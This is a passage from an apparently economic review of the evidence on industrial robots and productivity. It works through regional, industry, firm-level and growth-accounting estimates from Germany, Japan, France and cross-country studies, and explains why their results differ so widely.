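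Whether a country makes robots or only buys them may also affect the estimates, though none of these studies tests this. When Spanish carmakers buy German robots, output rises in the German towns that build them, even if those towns use few robots themselves. If these towns have low exposure, the comparison group grows faster and the German estimate is too low. A country that imports its robots has no such towns, so its estimate does not have this bias.

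Results can differ even within a country. Gathmann and Grimm (2023) used European patents to measure advances in robot technology and found that these advances reduced employment in German local labour markets, whereas Dauth and colleagues found no effect on total employment.

### Commuting, migration and local prices

Regional productivity figures treat output and workers as belonging to the same place, but some workers commute from elsewhere. Suppose a plant employs 1,000 people, 600 of whom live in the next county, and robots replace 100 of the commuters without changing output. Output per job at the plant's location rises by 11 per cent, but output per resident there does not change. The wage loss falls on the next county, which may have no robots and may be part of the comparison group. Larger regions contain both the home and the workplace of more commuters. When Dauth and colleagues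 merged the 402 counties into 141 regions, the job estimates kept their signs but became less precise. They reported this check for employment and wages, not for output per worker.

Companies with several plants are another source of error. Statistical offices often divide such a company's value added among its plants according to pay or employment. If a carmaker automates one plant and cuts its workforce there, this method assigns some of that plant's value added to other regions, so the measured productivity gain is too small.

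Migration changes which people are counted in a region's productivity figures. If jobs and output in a Japanese zone both grow by 2 per cent and population grows by 4 per cent, output per worker stays the same and output per resident falls by almost 2 per cent. Neither figure measures whether the zone is keeping people who would otherwise have left, which Adachi and colleagues regard as a benefit of robots. Arai and colleagues also found that robots shifted workers between Japanese regions. This migration can raise a region's output per worker because the newcomers are better educated. In Germany, the draft found no effect on total population, but the share of young workers with a degree rose faster in exposed counties.

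Prices probably matter most for the size of the German estimate. GDP per worker in the average county rose by 0.465 in logs between 1994 and 2014, or about 2.3 per cent a year. This is well above Germany's real productivity growth, so the figures are probably in current prices. Adjusting them with one national price index would not change the regression slope, because it would subtract the same amount from every county's log growth. If robots make cars cheaper, car towns produce more per worker but receive less per car, and the regional data show only the net effect on the value of output per worker.

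The industry estimates show how large this price effect could be. In the re-run of Graetz and Michaels's main regression, more than three quarters of the gain in output per hour went to buyers through lower prices. If the same share of the 1.9 per cent gain implied by the industry data went to buyers, about 0.4 per cent would remain, close to the German regional estimate of 0.53. The match may be a coincidence, since the periods and samples differ and the price estimate is uncertain. But if prices explain the gap, the German estimate measures mostly the gain that stayed in the car towns, and buyers elsewhere received the rest.

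## Other sources of variation: ageing, robot prices and simultaneous equations

Firms have more reason to automate when labour is expensive or robots are cheap. If robots save 30 per cent of the cost of a task, as Acemoglu and Restrepo assume for the United States, a 10 per cent rise in wages increases the saving to 36 per cent (1 − 0.7/1.1), and a 10 per cent fall in the cost of renting robots increases it to 37 per cent (1 − 0.7 × 0.9). Researchers can therefore use changes in wages or robot prices to predict adoption, provided that whatever caused those changes affects productivity only through robot adoption.

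Some economists use population ageing, which makes factory workers scarce, or the prices of different kinds of robot as sources of variation in robot use. Others model robots, employment and pay together. Most of these studies measure jobs and wages, so working out what they imply for productivity takes an extra step.

### Why ageing countries buy more robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) argue in *Demographics and Automation* that machines save more money as a population ages, because manual factory workers become scarce and their wages rise. In American census data, the ratio of blue-collar workers to office and service workers falls sharply from about age 50 or 55. Consistent with this account, robots reduced employment and wages in American commuting zones mainly among people aged 35 to 54.

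The measure of ageing is the change from 1990 to 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. It includes a forecast because a robot bought in the 2010s has to pay for itself over about twelve years. The outcome is the rise in robots per thousand industrial workers from 1993 to 2014 in 60 countries, excluding Japan because the definition used for its figures changed.

Ageing alone explains about 35 per cent of the variation in robot adoption across countries. An increase of ten percentage points in the ratio of older to middle-aged workers is associated with about 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of about 3. Germany aged faster than the United States, which accounts for about half of the difference in their robot adoption.

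The age structure may respond to technology, because young people move to countries with good jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore use birth rates between 1950 and 1984 as instruments for ageing, since robots did not influence how many children people had then. The 2SLS estimate is that an increase of 1 in the ratio adds 0.78 robots per thousand workers a year (standard error 0.22), close to the ordinary least squares estimate of 0.73. The first stage has an F-statistic of 19 in the full sample but only 8 among the 31 OECD members. When the fall in birth rates from 1960 to 1980 is the only instrument for those 31 countries, the F-statistic is 30 and the estimate rises from 1.01 to 1.28.

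Two further checks support the link between ageing and robot adoption. Ageing between 1950 and 1990 does not predict adoption after 1993, as it would if the countries that aged were simply more technically advanced. Acemoglu and Restrepo also find that ageing predicts adoption within a country when they compare 1993–2005 with 2005–2014 and remove each country's trend, although this estimate is less precise (0.92, standard error 0.48).

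### Productivity and labour's share by industry

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the effect of ageing, using birth rates as instruments for it. They test whether value added per worker grew faster in ageing countries in the industries easiest to automate, but they do not use ageing as an instrument for robots in a productivity regression.

The data cover 19 industries in 24 countries from 1995 to 2007, or 456 country-industry pairs. One measure of how easy an industry is to automate is Graetz and Michaels's share of replaceable hours. The other is a list by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) of the industries best suited to robots, which are cars, electronics, machinery, and chemicals with plastics and pharmaceuticals. The table shows the estimated effect of ten percentage points more ageing over the twelve years, with standard errors in brackets.

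| Comparison | Value added per worker (log change × 100), ordinary | Value added per worker, 2SLS | Labour's share (percentage points), ordinary | Labour's share, 2SLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average industry | −1.9 (3.8) | −1.6 (4.4) | −3.3 (1.2) | −3.0 (1.5) |
| 90th against 10th percentile of replaceable hours | 9.9 (4.2) | 16.2 (5.1) | −3.2 (2.4) | −1.8 (2.6) |
| BCG industries against the rest | 11.2 (4.5) | 13.7 (4.4) | −6.6 (2.9) | −7.0 (2.8) |

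Ageing has no clear effect on productivity in the average industry. But with ageing, industries that are easy to automate gain 10 to 16 log points relative to other industries, or roughly one percentage point of growth a year. Labour's share also falls more in these industries, but the difference is statistically significant only with the BCG list, and it becomes marginal when the regression includes country fixed effects.

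The fall in labour's share helps to interpret the productivity gain, because value added per worker equals pay per worker divided by labour's share. If the share falls from 60 to 53 per cent and pay does not change, value added per worker rises by 13 per cent, almost exactly the estimated gain for the BCG industries. The estimates therefore fit a case like the invented factory in the first section, where output per hour rises a lot and TFP hardly rises at all. They do not rule out a large TFP gain, which could have reached buyers as lower prices, but this regression does not measure it.

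The gain is also large relative to the number of robots. In the same 24 countries, ten points more ageing led to about 4 more robots per thousand workers over twelve years in industries at the 90th percentile of replaceable hours than in those at the 10th. For the BCG industries, the difference is about 5. If robots caused the whole gain, each additional robot per thousand workers would have raised value added per worker by 2.6 to 3.9 per cent, compared with the 1.9 per cent implied by the industry data of Graetz and Michaels. The true ratio is probably higher, because these estimates are likely to overstate the increase in robots. They use average yearly installations up to 2014, when firms were buying more robots than before 2007, and do not subtract robots that wore out.

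### Other routes from ageing to productivity

Ageing would be a valid instrument for robots only if it changed productivity through robots alone. The model in *Demographics and Automation* contains a direct effect that breaks this condition. When one worker moves from the middle-aged group to the older group, output changes in proportion to

V − W + R × m

where V is the wage of older workers, W is the wage of middle-aged workers, R is the rental price of a machine and m is the number of machines that firms add as a result. Suppose a middle-aged worker earns 60 and an older one 54. The change in age lowers output by 6, and the new machines have to be worth at least 6 to make up for it. Earnings tend to peak when people are in their forties, so the direct effect is probably negative. Bekhtiar and colleagues controlled for workers' ages partly to remove it.

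The estimate for the average industry is consistent with the two effects cancelling out, but it is too imprecise to confirm this. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 9 log points to a rise of about 6 for each ten points of ageing.

Country fixed effects remove any effect of ageing that all industries in a country share, such as slower growth in national spending, and adding them barely changes the 2SLS estimates. They don't remove effects that differ between factories and other workplaces, some of which would hide gains from automation. For example, older workers may lose more productivity on an assembly line than in an office, and an older population may buy fewer cars and more care services.

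Other effects would exaggerate the gains from robots. When factory workers are scarce, their wages rise and firms may stop making their least profitable products, which raises value added per worker without any new machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing countries also imported more numerically controlled machines, automatic welding machines, and weaving and knitting machines. These countries did not import more computers or vending machines, so a general taste for technology is a less likely explanation. An estimate that attributes the whole gain to robots includes the effect of the other industrial machines, which is a likely reason why the gain per robot is so large. The estimate is better evidence about industrial automation in general than about robots alone.

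The comparison of industries also depends largely on how factories did relative to farms, building sites and schools. If countries that aged quickly also had strong manufacturing exports for other reasons, the regression would show the same pattern. It would help to test whether ageing predicted productivity growth before the robots arrived, but for most of these countries EU KLEMS has value added by industry only from 1995.

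### Robot prices in Japan since 1978

*Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) studies Japan using robot prices as the source of variation in the cost saving from robots. Instruments based on robot adoption in similar countries work badly for Japan because it automated so early that no other country is comparable. The paper instead uses the Japan Robot Association's prices by application, which go back to 1978.

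Prices fell at different rates for different applications. Welding robots became steadily cheaper as makers adopted numerical control and replaced hydraulic drives with electric motors. Each industry's price is an average that depends on which robots it buys:

log robot price of an industry = sum over applications of (application's share of the industry's robot spending × log price of that application)

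Adachi and colleagues hold the spending shares at their initial level. The table shows the 1982 shares and the result of a hypothetical fall in log prices of 0.5 for welding, 0.1 for assembly and 0.2 for every other application.

| | Electrical machinery | Transport machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on welding robots, 1982 | 3.0% | 46.4% |
| Spending on assembly robots, 1982 | 76.3% | 7.1% |
| Spending on other robots, 1982 | 20.7% | 46.5% |
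| Fall in the industry's log robot price | 0.13 | 0.33 |

Carmakers in this example get a price cut more than twice as large as electronics firms do, because they weld more. The regressions relate the logs of robots, employment and output to this price for 13 industries, using data grouped into five-year periods from 1978 to 2017. They include industry and period fixed effects and control for workers' age and education, imports, offshoring and other technology.

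| Outcome | Effect of a 1% lower robot price |
|---|---|
| Robots in use | +1.54% (0.29) |
| Employment | +0.44% (0.08) |
| Employment, using prices paid by other industries | +0.53% (0.10) |
| Employment, using export prices of robots | +0.41% (0.04) |
| Real output, 1978–2012 | +0.62% (0.23) |
| Output price, without electrical machinery | −0.26% (0.11) |

Lower robot prices were associated with more robots and more jobs. Dividing the employment response (0.44) by the robot response (1.54) gives an employment gain of about 2.8 per cent for 10 per cent more robots. Adachi and colleagues attribute the gain to lower costs, which let industries cut prices and sell more, mostly to customers in Japan.

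They do not estimate productivity, but their results allow a rough calculation. If real output rises by 0.62 per cent and employment by 0.44 per cent, output per worker rises by about 0.18 per cent. This gain is smaller than the standard error on output alone, so it could easily be zero. It is equivalent to a gain of 1.2 per cent for 10 per cent more robots, above the 0.1 to 0.5 per cent in the industry studies discussed earlier, although output here may include purchased materials. Output per hour may have grown faster than output per worker, since in their regressions for Japanese commuting zones robots raised employment and shortened average hours by about the same percentage.

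The estimates are causal only if the prices of robot applications affect an industry solely through its robots, and the industry doesn't affect those prices. Carmakers buy so many welding robots that a boom in car sales could change the price of welding robots. A shortage would raise the price and hide part of the effect, while mass production would lower the price and exaggerate it. The two alternative prices in the table reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a worldwide car boom would also change export prices. The results held up when Adachi and colleagues left out the largest robot buyers, or one application at a time.

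A more serious problem is that the estimated fall in output prices is too large to come from cheaper robots alone. If an input makes up 1 per cent of an industry's costs, a 10 per cent cut in its price lowers those costs by 0.1 per cent. For output prices to fall by 0.26 per cent for each 1 per cent cut in robot prices, robots would have to make up about a quarter of all costs, and their actual share is far smaller. Adachi and colleagues recognise that robots were a small part of costs. In their model, the price also stands in for the growing number of tasks robots can do, which they cannot observe. Welding robots, for example, became cheaper and more capable at the same time.

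This explanation is reasonable, but it means that the price is a poor instrument for the number of robots. If each newer robot does more work, the price index predicts productivity through the robots' quality as well as their number. Adjusting for quality did not overturn the main result, but numerical control and electric motors also improved machine tools that are not robots, and a count of robots leaves out those tools. *Robots and Wage Polarization* (Adachi, 2024) measures the cost of buying Japanese robots for different occupations and faces the same difficulty. It uses an economic model to remove the part of wage and employment changes that comes from robots' new abilities.

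The estimate also depends heavily on the difference between cars and electronics, because electrical and transport machinery bought 68 per cent of the robots sold in Japan in 2017 and the regressions give more weight to industries that buy more. Any other reason why Japanese carmakers kept their workers while electronics firms cut theirs could be mistaken for an effect of cheap robots, although the controls for imports and offshoring should remove some of this bias.

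### Three effects on labour demand in Japanese industries

Dekle (2020), in *Robots and industrial labor*, studied Japanese industries from 1979 to 2012, during which the number of robots per thousand workers rose fifteenfold. The estimates concern the demand for labour, so they are only indirect evidence on productivity. Dekle's model, which builds on the work of Acemoglu and Restrepo, separates the effect of robots into three parts:

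change in labour demand = displacement effect + industry productivity effect + economy-wide effect

The task model already has a displacement effect and a productivity effect, which Dekle measures within each industry. The economy-wide effect arises because higher national output and income raise demand for every industry's products. Suppose robots take over the work of 20 people in an industry with 1,000 workers. Lower prices raise the industry's sales by 0.6 per cent, which creates about 6 jobs, and growth in national income raises sales by another 2 per cent, which creates about 20. The industry ends up with about 6 more workers.

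Dekle found no significant displacement effect. The productivity effect was positive and significant only in some regressions, while the economy-wide effect was always positive and highly significant. In a summary for the blog Econbrowser, Dekle calculates that the fifteenfold increase raised total employment by about 0.5 per cent and the number of employed high-school graduates by 1.5 per cent.

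Adachi and colleagues describe two instruments that Dekle uses to deal with reverse causality. One multiplies the replaceability of an industry's tasks by the growth of computer memory. The other multiplies the industry's dependence on middle-aged workers by the growth of Japan's elderly population. Unlike the fixed task shares of Graetz and Michaels, both instruments change over time, so they can be used with industry fixed effects. The exclusion restrictions are that better computers and an older population affect labour demand in these industries only through robots. Both are doubtful, because computers also run machine tools and stock control, and ageing can affect an industry in the other ways described above.

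The economy-wide effect is the least secure of the three. In data for one country, an effect that reaches every industry appears mainly as a difference between years. Japan's robot stock grew fastest in the 1980s, when the economy was booming, and levelled off in the 1990s, when the economy stagnated. The estimate may therefore include much of that boom. The results are also puzzling, because economy-wide gains from robots have to begin with lower costs in the industries that use them, and the evidence for those lower costs is weak.

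Even if all three estimates are right, they do not measure output per worker. An industry that hires 0.5 per cent more people and produces 0.5 per cent more has the same output per worker as before. Dekle writes that robots raised productivity in Japanese industries, lowered costs and raised average wages, but the regressions support this only indirectly, through the jobs that such gains should create.

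Both Japanese studies find that robots increased employment, but their estimates differ greatly. If 10 per cent more robots raise an industry's employment by 2.8 per cent, a fifteenfold increase would roughly double it relative to an industry with no increase. Dekle's figure for the whole country is half a per cent. Some of the gap is expected, because workers who join one industry often leave another. Differences in the robot data may also explain some of it. Dekle describes Japan as more than ten times as robot-intensive as the United States, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo report 13.8 robots per thousand industrial workers in Japan in 2014 and 8.4 in the United States.

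### Robots, employment and pay as a system

High wages may lead firms to buy robots, and robots may then change wages and employment. In an ordinary regression of labour costs on robots, these effects run together. Countries with expensive labour have more robots, so robots can seem to raise labour costs even if they lower them. Jung and Lim (2020), in *Industrial robots, employment growth, and labor cost*, address this with a panel of 42 countries and a separate equation for each outcome. In simplified form, the system is

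robots = a × labour cost + b × employment growth + exogenous variables + error

employment growth = c × robots + d × labour cost + exogenous variables + error

labour cost = e × robots + f × employment growth + exogenous variables + error

The exogenous variables describe each country's labour market, physical and human capital, and social environment. Jung and Lim measure labour cost both as hourly pay and as unit labour cost, which is the labour cost of producing one unit of output.

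They estimate the system by three-stage least squares (3SLS). The first stage predicts robots, employment growth and labour cost from all the exogenous variables. The second stage replaces the outcomes on the right-hand side of each equation with these predictions, as in 2SLS. The third stage estimates the correlations between the equations' errors and uses them to re-estimate all the equations jointly. A recession that lowers both employment growth and robot purchases, for example, would make the errors in those two equations correlated. Using these correlations makes the estimates more precise, but a mistake in one equation can distort the estimates of the others.

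As with any instrument, the estimates depend on which variables the researcher leaves out of each equation. Each equation above has two of the other outcomes on its right-hand side, so it must exclude at least two exogenous variables that appear elsewhere in the system. To estimate e, the effect of robots on labour cost, the excluded variables must change robot use or employment growth and have no direct effect on labour cost. 3SLS cannot correct the estimate if this assumption is wrong, and the assumption is hard to believe for the kinds of variable that Jung and Lim use. More physical capital lowers unit labour cost directly by raising output per hour, education raises pay, labour market rules influence wages, and an ageing society can have scarcer and more expensive factory workers.

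Jung and Lim find that higher labour costs lead to more robots. More robots in turn lower unit labour cost, raise hourly pay and slow employment growth, especially for low-skilled workers. The study therefore estimates labour outcomes, like Dekle's, but its two cost results together do imply something about productivity, because

unit labour cost = hourly pay / labour productivity

If workers earn 30 an hour and produce 10 units, each unit costs 3 in labour. In growth rates, the identity becomes

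productivity growth ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in unit labour cost

If robots raise hourly pay by 1 per cent and lower unit labour cost by 2 per cent, labour productivity must have risen by about 3 per cent. The signs of the two effects are enough to show that productivity rose by more than pay, as Jung and Lim also conclude. The size of the rise depends on both coefficients, which must measure the response to the same increase in robots. The two cost measures must also cover the same workers and use the same currency. If pay is in dollars and unit labour cost is in national currency, a rise in the national currency against the dollar looks like productivity growth.

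The industry data show the same pattern. In the re-run of Graetz and Michaels's main regression, output per hour rose by 0.66 in logs from the bottom to the top of the robot ranking and hourly wages by 0.04, so unit labour cost fell by 0.62. With industry fixed effects, it fell by 0.25. Both results could come from the same omitted causes, such as technical progress in countries and industries that also bought robots, so their agreement provides only limited reassurance.

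Changes in who has a job can also produce this combination of results. Suppose a country has 80 workers who earn 30 an hour and 20 who earn 15, for an average of 27. If robots replace 10 of the low-paid workers, average pay rises by about 5 per cent although nobody gets a raise. Output per hour also rises, partly because the replaced workers produced less than average. Jung and Lim find that low-skilled workers lose most, so this change in the workforce may explain some of the rise in pay and in implied productivity.

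Unit labour cost leaves out the cost of the robots, so it can fall without production becoming cheaper. In the hypothetical factory from the first section, it falls by 10 per cent even if the robots save no money.

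## From a regression coefficient to a country's growth

Graetz and Michaels convert their coefficient into a growth contribution by estimating how productive their 17 countries would have been in 2007 if robot density had stayed at its 1993 level. They use 0.35, the cautious estimate from the regression with country and industry fixed effects. Without the added robots, output per hour in the robot-using industries would have been about 16 per cent lower. These industries produce at most about a third of value added, so output per hour in the whole economy would have been 5.1 per cent lower. Over 14 years, that is about 0.36 percentage points a year, or 15 per cent of the average annual growth rate of 2.4 per cent.

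### How the ranking shapes the result

The 16 per cent figure depends very little on how many robots the industries bought. The coefficient applies to a country-industry pair's position in the ranking, from 0 to 1, and these positions average about one half in any ranking. Multiplying 0.35 by 0.5 gives 0.175 in logs, a fall of 16 per cent. If every industry had added a tenth as many robots and productivity had grown just as fast, the ranking, the coefficient and the estimated contribution to growth would all be the same.

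Agriculture, construction, utilities, and education and research added hardly any robots, but their average rank is about 0.36, so applying the coefficient means attributing up to 12 per cent of their output per hour to robots.

Bekhtiar and colleagues repeated the calculation with their own coefficients.

| Coefficient | Industries and method | Output per hour in 2007 without added robots | Growth contribution, points a year |
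|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | All 14, industry fixed effects | 5.1% lower | 0.36 |
| 0.374 | Manufacturing and mining, industry fixed effects | 3.5% lower | 0.25 |
| 0.614 | Manufacturing and mining, 2SLS, all controls | 4.4% lower | 0.31 |
| 1.207 | All 14, 2SLS, all controls | 13.5% lower | 0.96 |

The second coefficient is slightly larger than the first but gives a smaller contribution, because manufacturing and mining produce less of a country's output than all 14 industries together. Bekhtiar and his co-authors prefer the third estimate. Its contribution rises proportionally less than its coefficient, perhaps because the regressions with all the controls leave out four countries. The last row would mean that robots produced 40 per cent of all productivity growth in these countries. Bekhtiar and his co-authors call that unreasonably high and take it as another reason to drop the industries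 without robots.

Replacing the ranking with the raw change in robot density matters more than any of these choices. In the regression with country fixed effects and capital controls, the raw-density coefficient is 0.035. Robot density rose by about 1.3 robots per million hours on average, so without that increase output per hour would have been about 4.5 per cent lower in the 14 industries and about 1.5 per cent lower in the whole economy. The whole-economy effect is equivalent to 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. The same regression with ranks has a coefficient of 0.65, which implies more than 0.6 points a year.

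The estimate is also statistically imprecise. With both industry fixed effects and capital controls, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the growth contribution runs from about −0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year.

### Growth accounting with the cost of robots

Growth accounting can measure the contribution of robots without a regression:

contribution of robots = robots' share of national income × growth in robots per hour worked

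The method assumes that firms pay for a machine what it adds to output. So if payments for a type of machine make up 1 per cent of income, a 1 per cent increase in its quantity raises output by 0.01 per cent. Robots' share of income is the value of the robot stock times the user cost (the yearly cost of owning a dollar's worth of robots), divided by GDP. The user cost is the interest rate plus the depreciation rate plus the rate at which robot prices fall, because falling prices reduce the value of the robots a firm already owns.

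German figures show how small the result is. Germany had 4.1 robots per million hours worked in 2021, worth about $205,000 at $50,000 each. If an hour of work produces $60, a million hours produce $60 million, and the robots are worth 0.34 per cent of that. With 2 per cent interest, 10 per cent depreciation and robot prices falling by 3 per cent a year, the annual user cost is 15 per cent of the robots' value, so robots' share of income is about 0.05 per cent. If quality-adjusted robots per hour grow by 10 per cent a year, they contribute 0.005 percentage points to growth.

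Cette, Spiezia and Nobile did this calculation properly for 29 countries from 1960 to 2022 in *The contribution of robots to productivity and GDP growth in advanced economies*. They also did a second calculation, using the effect of a robot estimated by a regression in Graetz and Michaels's 2015 working paper. The table gives the contributions in percentage points a year.

| Country and period | From the cost of robots | From the regression coefficient |
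|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1995–2005 | 0.009 | 0.63 |
| Germany, 2005–2022 | 0.004 | 0.57 |
| Euro area, 1995–2005 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| United States, 1995–2005 | 0.002 | 0.11 |
| Japan, 1975–1995 | 0.0001 | 0.78 |

The two columns differ by a factor of 50 or more, partly because the first covers only capital deepening, while three quarters of the second is TFP. But the German figures for capital deepening alone in 1995–2005 are still far apart, at 0.009 and 0.15. The Japanese figure in the first column is hard to believe because it is a tenth of the American one for the same years, even though Japan had far more robots per hour worked. It may reflect a mistake in valuing Japanese robots.

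Cette and colleagues suspect that the IFR's figures undervalue robots and that their own price index misses some of the improvement in quality. Both are probably true, but neither is enough to close the gap. Counting software, safety equipment and engineering would roughly triple the value of the stock. The price index is more uncertain. Cette and colleagues use an American index for computers and similar equipment, which fell by about 8 per cent a year from 1990 to 2005. Over the same period, the IFR's method gives a fall of 11 per cent a year for American robots, and a Bank of Japan estimate gives 29 per cent for Japanese ones. Using 29 per cent in the German example raises both the user cost and the growth of the stock, which increases the contribution tenfold, to about 0.05 points.

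They add a third possibility, that the regression overstates the effect of robots. The coefficient in the second column, 0.144, is a 2SLS estimate based on the raw change in robot density. They call it an elasticity, but in their equations it is the effect of one more robot per million hours, which would raise output per hour by about 15 per cent. When Bekhtiar and colleagues re-ran the regression, the equivalent estimate was 0.173 for all 14 industries and 0.068 for manufacturing and mining, and the first stage was weak in both. With 0.068, the German contribution of 0.63 would fall to about 0.3.

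In an earlier paper, *Growth factors in developed countries*, Cette, Devillard and Spiezia (2020) cover 30 countries up to 2019 and use only the second approach, with the same 0.144. Their figures resemble those of Graetz and Michaels because both come from the same regressions, so the resemblance does not confirm the original result. For years without IFR data, they estimated the number of robots from each country's stock of computers, software and telecommunications equipment, which makes the early figures even weaker.

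### Adding up the cost savings

Restrepo's formula for the TFP gain in the task model offers another route that needs no productivity regression. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. With the labour share, the three workers replaced per robot and the 30 per cent saving that Acemoglu and Restrepo assume, the gain is

0.67 × 0.3% × 0.3 = 0.06%

over the whole period, or 0.004 percentage points a year. Western Europe added 1.6 robots per thousand workers, which gives about 0.007 points.

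Output per hour rises by more than TFP. If the displaced workers find equally productive jobs, their work adds about 0.2 per cent to American output. If they stop working, output per hour rises by 0.3 per cent. Either way, the contribution to annual growth is 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points.

Different assumptions do not raise these numbers much. If robots were free, the saving would be 100 per cent and the American TFP gain would be 0.2 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention estimates that a robot is three times as productive as a person at welding, six times at laying bricks and nine times at assembling smartphones. If nine times were typical, the gain would triple to 0.18 per cent. To reach 5.1 per cent with a saving of 30 per cent, robots would have had to take on a quarter of all the work in the economy. Each robot would then have replaced about 250 people in the United States, or 160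 in western Europe.

The estimated gain stays small even if robots spread quickly. The Boston Consulting Group's more aggressive 2015 forecast implied 5.25 more robots per thousand American workers by 2025. The formula gives a TFP gain of 0.3 per cent from that increase, or 0.03 percentage points a year.

### Why the answers are so far apart

| Method | Growth contribution, percentage points a year |
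|---|---|
| Regression on ranks, all 14 industries, 1993–2007 | 0.36 |
| Regression on ranks, manufacturing and mining, 1993–2007 | 0.25 |
| Regression on raw density, all 14 industries, 1993–2007 | about 0.1 |
| Cost of robots, euro area, 1995–2005 | 0.005 |
| Cost savings, United States, 1993–2007, TFP | 0.004 |
| Cost savings, United States, 1993–2007, output per hour | 0.01 to 0.02 |

The regressions include the gains from everything else that changed where robots arrived, while the other methods count only the robots' own cost or the wages they save. The regressions are closer to the right answer if those additional gains depended on robots, and the other methods are closer if the gains would have happened anyway.

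The implied return on a robot is so high that it suggests the regression estimates include productivity gains that robots did not cause. With the raw-density coefficient of 0.035, one more robot per million hours raises output per hour by about 3.6 per cent. If those hours produce $60 million, the robot adds more than $2 million a year, although it costs perhaps $150,000 to buy and install. A firm facing such returns would keep buying robots until the gain from the next one was close to its cost. The first robots in an industry may be worth much more than the last, but an average gain of around 90 times the yearly cost is hard to reconcile with firms having only a few robots per million hours.

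The cost-based figures are probably too low. They leave out better quality, less waste and fewer injuries, and the value of the robot stock excludes most of the cost of installation. A rough check using the industry data gives a higher figure. Graetz and Michaels estimate that robots supplied about 2 per cent of capital services in the 14 industries. If capital's share of income is 30 per cent, robots' share of value added there was 0.6 per cent. Robot density rose to about two and a half times its starting level, so capital deepening from robots raised output per hour in these industries by about 0.55 per cent over 14 years. For the whole economy, that is a little over 0.01 percentage points a year, more than twice the euro-area figure in the table but only a thirtieth of the 0.36 points.

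### Gains and losses outside the industry

Scaling up an industry coefficient can overstate or understate robots' contribution to a country's growth, because it ignores their effects on industries that don't use them and changes in the robot-using industries' share of the economy.

Cheaper goods from robotised factories help other industries. A builder who pays less for vans may buy more of them and get more done in an hour. If robots raise output per hour by 10 per cent in carmaking and by 1 per cent in construction, a regression that compares the two finds an effect of 9 per cent. Scaling this up to the whole country understates the gain in carmaking and leaves out the gain in construction, so the national estimate is too low. Ghodsi and colleagues tried to measure effects along supply chains, but their estimates changed sharply with the choice of controls, so the size of the gain to other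 industries is unknown.

The national gain can be smaller if workers move to less productive industries. In an economy where 20 factory workers produce 100 each and 80 service workers produce 60 each, total output is 6,800. If robots raise output per factory worker by 10 per cent, the usual calculation multiplies that by the factories' 29 per cent share of output, which gives a national gain of 2.9 per cent. But if customers want no more factory goods than before, the factories need only about 18 workers. The other two move to services, where they produce 60 each, so total output rises to about 6,909, a gain of 1.6 per cent. If cheaper factory goods sold so well that factories hired more people, the gain would be larger than 2.9 per cent.

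Industries also compete with the same industry abroad, so a gain for a robotised industry in one country may come from a loss in another. Bekhtiar and colleagues make this point about jobs, but it applies to productivity too. If German carmakers with robots take orders from British ones, German plants run closer to full capacity and British plants further below it. Suppose output per hour rises by 2 per cent in Germany and falls by 2 per cent in Britain. The two countries together have gained nothing, but a regression that compares them attributes a difference of 4 percentage points to robots. The estimates with industry fixed effects, including the 0.35, rely on this kind of comparison.

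### French firms that imported robots

Firm-level data show how much of the gain belongs to adopters and how much may come from their rivals. *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* covers 57,110 French manufacturers, of which only 859 imported a robot between 1994 and 2013. By 2013, adopters had 8 per cent of jobs and 14 per cent of value added among manufacturers that existed throughout the period.

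The paper compares each firm before and after its first robot import with other firms in the same narrow industry and year. After adoption, sales were 26 per cent higher, employment 11 per cent higher and value added per worker 6 per cent higher. Adopters were already expanding, so the sales and employment estimates partly reflect earlier success. Before adoption, their value added per worker was not clearly growing faster than other firms'. The paper also measures each firm's exposure to automation, using the share of its workers in 1994 whom robots could replace and how suitable its industry was for robots. More exposed firms lost jobs relative to others, and their value added per worker rose.

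The industry as a whole gains less than the firms with robots, because some of their extra sales came from rivals without robots. If one of ten equal firms raises its sales by 26 per cent and total demand stays the same, each of the other nine loses about 3 per cent. The French data do not show how much of the gain came from new customers and how much from rivals' customers. Cette and colleagues cite a Dutch study by Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2023), which found that value added and hours rose at firms with robots, while their competitors in the same industry did worse.

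Moving sales to adopters can still raise the industry's productivity. The shares of jobs and value added imply that French adopters produced nearly 90 per cent more per worker than other firms. Only about 6 per cent came with the robots, so most of the gap has other causes, such as size and skills. If one more worker in every hundred moved from an ordinary firm to an adopter and produced as much as the adopter's other workers, average value added per worker would rise by about 0.8 per cent, even though no firm had become more productive. An industry regression includes this gain, which is missed when a firm is compared only with its own past.

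The firm estimates imply a small national contribution. A 6 per cent gain at firms with 14 per cent of manufacturing value added amounts to about 0.8 per cent for manufacturing as a whole. If manufacturing is 15 per cent of the economy, the national gain is 0.12 per cent, or 0.006 percentage points a year over two decades. Cette and colleagues' regression-based figure for France is 0.17 points a year for 1995–2005. The firm data omit robots bought from French makers and exclude the two largest French carmakers, which must have owned a large share of the country's robots. But for the two figures to match, the missing robots would have to account for more than 95 per cent of the gain.

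### Steam and information technology

Bekhtiar and colleagues compare their estimate of 0.25 points a year with the contribution of steam power, which added about 0.35 points a year to British labour productivity growth between 1850 and 1910, according to an estimate by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2004). On these figures, robots contributed about 70 per cent as much as steam, or slightly more than steam with the original estimate of 0.36. The comparison favours robots because steam's contribution lasted 60 years and totalled more than 20 per cent, against 5.1 per cent for robots in 14 years. The steam estimate also comes from growth accounting, while the robot estimates come from regressions. Growth accounting for robots gives figures around 0.005 points a year, about a seventieth of steam's contribution.

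The comparison with information technology has the same problem. Cette and colleagues attribute 0.32 of the euro area's 1.19 points of annual productivity growth between 1995 and 2005 to robots, and 0.24 to computers, software and telecommunications equipment. But the robot figure includes TFP and the information technology figure does not. Through capital deepening alone, robots contributed 0.08 points, a third of the information technology figure, and this estimate also depends on the 0.144 coefficient. In 2021, the stock of information technology was worth at least 50 times as much as the stock of robots, so robots could match its contribution only if each dollar spent on them earned a far higher return.

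New technologies can take decades to raise productivity. The first working dynamo dates from 1868, but factories did not make full use of electric power until the 1920s and 1930s. This argument is weaker for robots than for newer technologies, because General Motors installed its first industrial robot in 1961, 46 years before the end of the period Graetz and Michaels studied.
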